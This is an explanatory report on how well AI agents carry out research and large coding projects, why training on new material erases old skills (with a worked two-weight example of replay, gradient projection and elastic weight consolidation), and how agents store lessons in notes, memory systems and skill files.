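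The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data given to a model that makes predictions from tables differ from the expected data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and web access. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in to patch a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for more readable drafts. They gave no advice on the research itself.

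Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, objected that:

- the five main personality traits looked hand-picked
- the training data were few and poorly justified
- one of the measures might be circular
- the agent's method, which steered a model by changing its weights, did no better than steering its internal activity when both had the same capacity, so it was unclear why the method mattered

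Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the other paper's logic. The agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't reveal a change in the data, and concluded that no internal signal could, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". He also saw no positive contribution beyond earlier work. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

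The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then used most of the remaining 110 hours before its original deadline to write a paper about why they had failed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

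The AI reviewers spotted many of the weaknesses that Africa and Nguyen later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. These results therefore don't show whether models can already judge research better than they can do it.

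In the agents' favour, Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to disguise failed experiments, and both human reviewers found minor results that interested them. The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness to check whether Opus 4.8 or its harness had caused the problems. The new agent found more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and again ran experiments too small to support a contribution.

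Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would still fail on both questions in a random pair a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures out of two rule out only success rates above about 78%. The rerun adds little because it reused one of the two questions.

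The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The conference is also not a perfectly consistent standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But these two papers were not borderline, and the logs are more informative than the scores because they show similar mistakes on both questions and with both models.

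### Half a million lines in 11 days

The same group had previously found that an agent could build and publish an iPhone app. In May 2026, agents succeeded at a much larger project when Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original was 535,496 lines long (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The agents took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

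Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product. Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found a matching, then unreleased version in his own copy of Claude Code.

The job was enormous, but its goal was unusually clear. Sumner wanted the new program to keep the old one's behavior and structure, so an agent that was unsure what a piece of code should do could read the original. People had already made the kind of design decisions that agents handle badly in *SlopCodeBench*.

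The new version was also easy to check. Bun's test suite makes about a million checks, and because it is written in a third language, it could test the new version without being translated. The compiler for Rust, the new language, is the program that turns Rust code into something a computer can run, and it rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

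About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing each other's work by using the version-control system carelessly. Sumner stopped them, changed their instructions, and then divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and the agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours. They spent much of the remaining time getting the tests to pass and tidying the code.

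Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When he found a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the process that produced it, so one correction could improve many files. Working this way, one expert using agents finished in 11 days what would have taken a team a year. Nobody has repeated the project without such a supervisor, so it doesn't show that agents could have finished it alone.

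### Automated research inside the laboratories

On 6 September OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

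By OpenAI's own count, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. That figure leaves out the failures. If agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's charts of success rates exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. An intervention could be anything from renewing a password to correcting the whole approach, so the intervention figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking people did.

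OpenAI's other figures measure activity more than results. Its agents put in about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Gear Live (2026), but an agent can work for hours without discovering anything. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, when researchers also had far more computing power. Most of the agents' work was coding, evaluation, troubleshooting and monitoring, with little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that the figures "can be hard to interpret" and that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much.

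In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may overrate work that only looks finished, as the Center for AI Safety's model judge did. People still supervise the work Claude leads, so even an accurate 26% would not mean that Claude had replaced a quarter of the researchers.

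The two companies' figures can't be compared, because one concerns the kind of task an agent can do and the other the share of work it leads. Neither conflicts with what Kirgis and colleagues found, which is that the agents they studied were good at carrying out a defined experiment but poor at deciding which experiment would answer the question.

### Clear goals, cheap checks and human help

| Work | Goal | Checks available to the agent | Human help | Result |
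|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Match an existing program | Compiler, full test suite, AI reviewers | Engineer supervised for most of 11 days | In use |
| *SlopCodeBench* | Meet written requirements that grow in stages | Its own tests only | None | 14.8% of stages, no complete problem |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Clear request, with details scattered or changing | Its own inspection | Simulated user answers questions | 20.6% of tasks completed |
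| Remote Labor Index | Satisfy a client's brief | AI critic | None | 15.8% of projects |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Experiments, AI reviewers | Technical help, more time, request for clearer writing | Two rejections |
| OpenAI's research intern | Complete a well-defined research task | Varies by task | In over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | No independent score |

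A clear goal helps most when the agent can also test its progress. Orlanski and colleagues can score a program automatically, but their agents never see the tests and have to think of the edge cases themselves. Sumner's agents, by contrast, could rerun the test suite until it passed, just as a model can keep submitting a proof to Lean.

The kind of feedback matters too. Both Sumner's agents and those of Kirgis and colleagues had AI reviewers. Sumner's reviewers reported faults such as code that would free the same memory twice, which another agent could correct and test. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study objected to the research agents' choice of data or the importance of their question. Fixing those problems required large changes, which the agents rarely attempted.

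It's harder to say how much the human help contributed, because the project with the clearest goal and the best checks also had the most supervision. The selection of cases also exaggerates the contrast, since Sumner had a success to write about, while test designers look for tasks that agents can't yet do. A fairer experiment would give the research agents a supervisor who spent half an hour a day asking whether their experiments could answer the question. If the agents' papers then improved greatly, it would mean they had needed only a little human judgement at the right moments, which employers could supply long before agents can work alone.

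## Why training on new material erases old skills

When a supervisor corrects an agent, the obvious way to make the correction last is to train the model on it. But this would store the correction in the same weights that store everything else the model can do.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the damage can be. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that include a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it got none of them right.

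People forget more gradually than the network did. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly. The network's forgetting was catastrophic because it was sudden and complete.

### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers

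w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights start at (1, 1). In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2, which the model already produces. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 3, but the model produces 1.

Training on B reduces the loss ½(answer − 3)². The gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, is the error multiplied by the input. The error starts at 1 − 3 = −2, so the first gradient is (−2, 0). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it raises w₁ and doesn't change w₂. With a step size of 0.5, the weights go from (1, 1) to (2, 1), then to (2.5, 1), and converge to (3, 1).

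The model now gets B right but outputs 4 on A. The loss for B doesn't include the error on A, so nothing in the calculation prevents the damage. Weights of (3, −1) would solve both tasks, giving 3 on B and 3 − 1 = 2 on A. Training on B alone can't reach them because w₂ has no effect on B, so it never changes.

How much training on B damages A's answer depends on how much their inputs overlap. Multiplying A's input (1, 1) by B's input (1, 0) number by number and adding the results gives an overlap of 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the overlap would have been zero, and training on B would have left A's answer unchanged. In a larger network, the damage depends on the overlap between the internal activity that different inputs produce. French argued that catastrophic forgetting was largely a consequence of this overlap. But overlap also lets a network apply what it has learned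 to new cases, and methods that reduced it often made networks worse at generalising.

### Replay

Replay mixes old material into the new training. In the example, the model trains on A and B together, with the loss

½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

The first step again leads to (2, 1), because A has no error yet. The model then answers 3 on A, so A's gradient pushes both weights down while B's pushes w₁ up. The two pushes on w₁ cancel, and w₂ falls to 0.5. Training continues until the weights reach (3, −1), where both answers are right.

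Replay also works on much larger models. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. Researchers taught these models new material with almost no loss on the old by mixing in a small amount of the original training text and adjusting the step size.

This method requires keeping the old data, which Chen and colleagues note can burden storage and put privacy at risk. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed feeding random inputs into the trained network, recording its outputs, and mixing these pairs into the new training in place of the old data. According to French, this greatly reduced forgetting but didn't work as well as real examples.

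The two-weight model shows why substitute examples help only if they resemble the old ones. Suppose the random input is (2, 1), for which the original model answers 3. Training on this pair together with B leads to the weights (3, −3), which preserve the recorded answer but give 0 on A. If the random input is instead (2, 2), with a recorded answer of 4, training does reach (3, −1).

Language models can write better substitutes for old training data, since they produce text like the text they trained on. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a tiny model four tasks in sequence, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when they had a copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and added those examples to the training data.

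The researchers also trained a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced passages about clinical trials, Cinderella and Python programming. During training, they penalised the model for changing its predictions on such text, using the same measure of drift used in reinforcement learning. This almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on another developer's pretraining text increased forgetting, possibly because the model had to learn that text as well.

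### Gradient projection

Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would interfere with earlier tasks. In the example, the answer to A stays the same as long as w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the safe direction is (1, −1). B pushes the weights in the direction (2, 0), and the part of that push along the safe direction is (1, −1). Training therefore raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount until the weights reach (3, −1).

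The method can run out of safe directions. Once the two-weight model has learned A and B, any change in its weights will spoil at least one of the answers. If a third task has the input (0, 1) and the answer 5, the model can't learn it without forgetting A or B. A large network has far more safe directions, but every skill the developer protects uses up some of them.

### Elastic weight consolidation

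Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared their method to attaching each weight to its old value with a spring. The springs are stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. Training on B then minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to A, and λ sets the overall strength of the springs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Fisher information for Fᵢ, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on A are to a change in that weight. In the example both weights matter equally to A, so F = (1, 1). With λ = 1, the quantity to minimise is

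½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

Training stops at (2, 1), where the model answers 3 on A and 2 on B. It is wrong by 1 on each task.

Changing λ only moves the error from one task to the other. With λ = 0.1, the model is wrong by about 1.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and with λ = 10 the errors are reversed. No value of λ gives (3, −1), because neither the loss on B nor the penalty moves w₂ away from 1.

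The cause is a simplification known as the diagonal approximation, which judges each weight separately and ignores how weights interact. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in the two weights since task A. The error on A is d₁ + d₂, so an exact penalty would be

½(d₁ + d₂)² = ½(d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + d₂²)

The diagonal approximation drops the middle term, 2d₁d₂, which represents how a fall in w₂ can offset a rise in w₁. Moving to (3, −1) changes the weights by 2 and −2. The exact penalty for this move is 0, but the diagonal penalty is 4. With the exact penalty, the total loss would be the same as in replay, and training would reach (3, −1).

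An exact penalty is impractical for a large network, because a model with a billion weights would need a table of 10^18 numbers. The Kronecker-factored approximation is a compromise that includes interactions between weights within the same layer (*Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). Ritter, Botev and Barber used it to keep accuracy above 90% over a sequence of 50 tasks (*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2018).

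Those tasks were versions of a standard test in which a network recognises handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used the same kind of test. Their network kept more of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly when the springs on all weights were equally stiff. It learned both when each spring's stiffness reflected the weight's importance. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

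Kirkpatrick and colleagues then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games and scored each game up to one point, with one point meaning human-level play. With ordinary training, the total score never rose above one point. With elastic weight consolidation, the agents learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks. The agents also replayed recent experience and had a few weights reserved for each game, so the result did not come from elastic weight consolidation alone.

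To find out what limited the method, the researchers changed weights that were irrelevant according to Fᵢ, and the agents' scores fell. The approximation can therefore leave important weights unprotected, as well as block harmless changes like the one in the two-weight example.

### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the ability to keep what a system has learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. In elastic weight consolidation, raising λ increases stability but reduces plasticity. The solution at (3, −1) shows that this trade-off isn't always necessary. Marek and colleagues argue that a model can have both if its training includes some signal about the old material and it has enough spare capacity.

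To test the effect of capacity, they trained two small language models, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then taught both more Spanish, with a penalty for forgetting. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model had little capacity left, like the two-weight model after A and B, and could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

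Very long training can also damage a network's plasticity, its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers scored each network only on its current task, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

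In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain the decline, because the network kept training on all the earlier images. A simulated walking ant also lost the ability to adapt when the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps.

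Many units in these networks had become almost permanently inactive. Suppose the two-weight model outputs zero whenever its answer would be negative, as units in many networks do. If its weights reach (−1, −1), it outputs zero on both A and B, and a small change in either weight doesn't change those outputs. The gradient is then zero, so more training on A and B will never change the weights.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful unit with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing connections start at zero so it doesn't disturb what the network can already do. In the 100-object experiment, continual backpropagation replaced roughly one unit in the last layer every 200 training steps and eliminated the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

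These networks were small, and Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear when a network learns only a few tasks. They considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Their results are a reason to test for the problem in a model that would train on new work for years, but they don't show that today's language models lose plasticity.

### How much language models forget

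*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 overview, says that deep networks "almost completely lack this ability to learn continually". Measurements on released language models show less forgetting than this suggests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, using 12 public benchmarks.

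Harmon and colleagues checked individual questions because an average can hide forgetting. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-choice questions right both before and after training. It may have lost 80 correct answers and gained 80 others. Under their correction, about 30 of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. That leaves an estimated 50 questions, or 5% of the test, that the model really forgot, even though its average score didn't change.

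Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Training base models to follow instructions or to reason often brought large gains in mathematics, but forgetting was greater in general knowledge, especially on questions about culture. Models specialised in mathematics forgot more than those specialised in code. These were finished models that developers had chosen to release, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if a company simply trained a model on each day's work.

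The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that they generally did. Marek and colleagues found the same among models of different sizes that predicted their original training text equally well, though replay helped far more than size did. But Hou and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights.

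One possible reason for the conflict is that larger models have more knowledge to lose. After correcting for guesses, a model that scores 40% on four-choice questions can answer about 20% of them without guessing, and one that scores 80% can answer about 73%. The higher-scoring model could lose more percentage points and still keep a larger share of its original knowledge.

### Erased or harder to reach

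A model that gives a wrong answer after training on new material may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained on code could respond to a question about a US president by putting the answer inside a program. Showing it a few examples of the right format reduced the problem. According to French, early researchers had similarly found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often, but not always, relearn it very quickly.

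Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied how knowledge can become inaccessible and then return. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of fictional people. The first group's details, such as home towns, came from one list of answers, and the second group's came from another. They then trained the model on new people whose details all came from the second list. Its recall of the first group collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall partly recovered as the model learned them, even though the first group never reappeared in the training, and then slowly declined.

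The collapse happened because the new facts all pushed the model towards answers on the second list. Suppose the model is naming someone's home town. It gives Boston a score of 5 and Chicago 3, both from the first list, and gives Denver, from the second, a score of 1. If training adds 6 to every answer on the second list, Denver wins with 7. But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the old information is still there. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this shared shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact and was a real loss of information.

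Palit and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights. The old facts partly came back as training continued when the new facts were random details about invented people, but they stayed inaccessible when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each block of weights restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. The repair also removed some of the new facts. They tested only one pretrained model, so their results don't show how much forgetting in general is reversible.

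*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found damage that was much harder to undo, concentrated in the weights that produce the scores for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A likely reason is that each training step raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the others, so the score of a token that never appears only falls. Repairing these weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had forgotten. A one-line change to the training algorithm prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights.

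### The comparison with the brain

Researchers have long looked to the brain for solutions. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that two brain regions divide the work of learning. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex gradually picks out what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then trains the neocortex on what it has stored, a process that resembles replay. According to Transformer, the hippocampus also reduces overlap between memories by using relatively separate groups of neurons for them.

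Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew on a different finding. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months. If researchers erase those changes, the mouse loses the skill. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, similarly protects important weights.

Rats have a hippocampus, but it doesn't seem to prevent this kind of forgetting in every case. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second wait no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as though they had completely forgotten it. But rats that had first learned both waits together could later switch between them quickly. French notes that a simple neural network would behave in almost exactly the same way.

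## Keeping lessons in context, notes and skill files

Storing a correction as text does not change the model's weights, so it avoids the damage that training can do to older skills. If the harness puts last month's lesson into a frozen model's context, the model behaves as though it had learned it.

### The memory cycle

For the accounts assistant, one full cycle looks like this:

1. Act: the assistant prepares a first-quarter summary that starts in January.
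2. Receive feedback: the accountant rejects it because the company's financial year starts in April.
3. Write a lesson: the harness shows the model the conversation and asks for a reusable rule. The model writes, "When someone asks for a quarterly summary, start the financial year in April."
4. Store it: the harness saves the rule outside the model, perhaps with a title and a question that would lead to it, such as "When does the financial year start?"
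5. Retrieve it: in July the accountant asks for another summary. The assistant searches its memory, and the harness adds the rule to the context.
6. Act again: the model reads the rule and starts in April.

For a correction to improve later work, the assistant must write a correct lesson, find it and follow it. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, all three will succeed in only about 73% of cases.

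To find a lesson, many systems turn the request and each stored text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They score each stored text by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers for the request and adding the results, as in the overlap calculation for the two-weight model. Texts on similar subjects tend to score highly, but a lesson on the right subject may still be useless for the task.

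### Five ways to store experience

The simplest design writes no lessons at all. The harness keeps the full history of earlier jobs and puts it in the context.

A self-edited notepad is a document that the model revises as it works. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a research system, keeps problem-solving strategies this way.

Mem0, which Prateek Chhikara and colleagues introduced in 2025, stores short facts. In its original design, a language model picks facts out of a conversation and compares each with the most similar facts already stored. It then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing. Only facts that match a later request go into the context.

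ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, maintains a playbook made up of separate pieces of advice. A language model attempts the task, reviews what went right or wrong, and proposes changes to particular entries. Each entry has a count of how often it helped or did harm. ACE makes small edits because rewriting a whole document tends to lose detail.

Skill files can also contain programs. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each skill is a folder of written instructions, prompts and scripts. The agent chooses a skill, uses it, and receives a verdict on the result. After a failure, a language model identifies the skill most likely to have caused it and rewrites that skill's files. If a skill keeps failing, the system restructures it or creates a new one. The system then tests the changed skill and restores the old version if the test fails.

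| Design | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Actions, results and feedback | Nothing until the context window is full |
| Self-edited notepad | The latest version of the notes | Most details of the original work, and earlier wording |
| Mem0 | Short facts | Most of the conversation around them |
| ACE | Pieces of advice and how often each one helped | Most of the attempts that led to the advice |
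| Memento-Skills | Instructions, prompts, code and success rates | Most of the step-by-step record of past attempts |

Zhou and colleagues also trained the program that chooses a skill to favour skills that work over ones that only sound relevant. It ranked the right skill first for 60% of 140 test requests, compared with 54% for an ordinary embedding model and 32% for keyword matching. The share of tasks completed was almost the same, at 80% compared with 79% for the embedding model.

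### Memory in products

Claude Code's saved notes and Anthropic's memory tool are commercial versions of the self-edited notepad. Agents can also use skills that someone else wrote. A skill is usually organised around a file named SKILL.md, which the agent loads when a task seems to call for it (Dong, Gao and colleagues, *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, 2026). *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that public marketplaces offer tens of thousands of skills. A company can therefore give an agent a procedure on its first day, without waiting for it to learn by making mistakes.

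### A test on banking tasks

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested the whole cycle on agents that serve bank customers. The memory system, Spark, comes from their employer, the Memory Company.

The study used 97 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Another language model plays a customer whose goal the agent can't see. The agent can change records in a simulated bank database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. It starts without the bank's rules and has to search about 700 policy documents for them.

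Mistral Large, a model whose weights are public, attempted each task four times under three conditions. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second agent found out after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson from that. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer. A third agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. It had to turn this into a rule of the form "WHEN this happens, THEN do that", and the software would not save a rule that left out a decisive detail.

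| Condition | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Solved among the 84 the baseline never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search only | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 0 |
| Memory, told only success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 5 |
| Memory, given the correct actions after failure | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 22 |

The improvement over document search was therefore 2.6-fold with corrections and 1.6-fold with a bare verdict.

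The experiment was well controlled. The baseline had access to all the policy documents, so the extra gain came from memory. Each condition used the same tasks, and both memory conditions began with an empty store. The agents attempted every task once before repeating any. On first attempts, the three agents solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. On later attempts, the baseline's results stayed roughly flat, while the agent with corrections solved 18, 16 and then 23 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

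Some of the 22 newly solved tasks may be due to chance rather than memory. The 84 tasks were those the baseline had failed in all four attempts, and it might have solved a few with four more attempts, even without memory. According to the published results for each task, the agent with corrections solved 3 of the 22 on its first attempt, before it had received any feedback on them. It solved 13 of the 22 only once.

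It is unclear whether the agent learned general lessons or stored answers. Tablan and colleagues argue that it learned, because the simulated customer's words vary and memories written by one model helped another. Mistral Large reached 28.9% using memories that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would also have helped.

The first attempts are more informative. By the end of that round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-attempt scores were no better than the baseline's. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from one rarely apply to another. Their experiment is good evidence that an agent can reuse a correction when the same situation returns, but little evidence of broader expertise. They ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct, which it would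 not be in an ordinary office.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent can damage its notes by trying to improve them. The researchers selected 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on these puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. Both methods used the same solutions, so the damage came from the repeated updates.

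In a related test, they compared several ways of updating the memory:

| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Editing old lessons did harm, and so did seeing them, because a faulty lesson could influence the next one. The model also lost some information when it first turned a record into a lesson.

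The rule about April could deteriorate in the same way. It is correct for the parent company, but the assistant may also have a note about a subsidiary whose year starts in January. If it merges the two notes and drops the company names, it could apply the wrong month to either company. Zhang and colleagues found a similar fault in a simulated online shop, where one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

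More capable models also had this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their memories for 400 steps and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 finished at 68%, below its 78% without memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 28% to 18%. GLM 5.2 ended where it started, at 22%, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 48% overall. A ten-point difference is only five puzzles if they used their usual set of 50, so the scores for individual models are uncertain.

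Keeping the full history often worked better than keeping written lessons. On simulated household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 79% with ACE's playbook of lessons and 90% with all the earlier records in its context. On tasks involving everyday apps, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with any version of the records. Written lessons can therefore help, but an agent that also keeps the records can check a doubtful lesson or rewrite it.

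### Skills that cause failures

A skill can also do harm without being rewritten. Dong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills and with none, then looked for tasks where it failed with one skill but succeeded with another or with none. They confirmed 125 such failures. The successful run used no skill in 38 of them and a different skill in the other 87.

Only two of the failures came from applying a skill outside its proper scope. In 86 cases, a relevant skill led the agent to get part of the task wrong or leave it out. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With one skill, the agent calculated

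(exports − imports) / GDP

and forgot to multiply by 100. In another case, the agent followed a skill's example, which had settings for searching documents but none for choosing a model. The task required both, and the agent supplied only the settings in the example.

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used far more time or computing. Excessive checking was the most common cause, accounting for 67 cases. An agent can waste hours on a minor change by following a checklist written for a major one.

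Dong and colleagues searched for failures, so these counts don't show how often skills do harm. An agent that succeeds half the time will sometimes, by chance, fail with a harmless skill and succeed without it. They reduced this problem by reading the records of each case but couldn't rule out chance entirely. The benchmark SkillsBench gives a better idea of how often skills do harm. Its expert-selected skills helped on average but lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

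### Lessons applied to the wrong tasks

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured what happens when an agent uses a good lesson too widely. Their agent repaired faulty programs from nine families of tasks. It learned a short skill for boundary errors, such as leaving out the last item in a range. The researchers then reused the same saved repairs to compare three policies:

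| Use of the boundary skill | Average score |
|---|---|
| On every task | 0.713 |
| Never | 0.775 |
| Only on boundary tasks | 0.816 |

The skill produced a gain of 0.041 when the agent used it only where it belonged. Using it everywhere else as well caused a loss of 0.103, about two and a half times as large. Someone testing the skill only on boundary tasks would have approved it and missed the harm.

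In 27 further runs with the task families in random order, an agent that kept skills within their own families scored 0.055 higher on average than one that never learned. But these were artificial tasks with family labels. In an office, the assistant would have to recognise without a label that a request concerns the subsidiary and not the parent company.

### Older lessons crowded out

A memory with limited space can lose old lessons as new ones arrive. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, which built up notes on one area of mathematics and then continued with another while their weights stayed fixed. Average accuracy in the first area fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the researchers protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful.

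The loss is much smaller than the collapse of McCloskey and Cohen's network and easier to repair. If the harness keeps a copy of a deleted note, it can restore the note.

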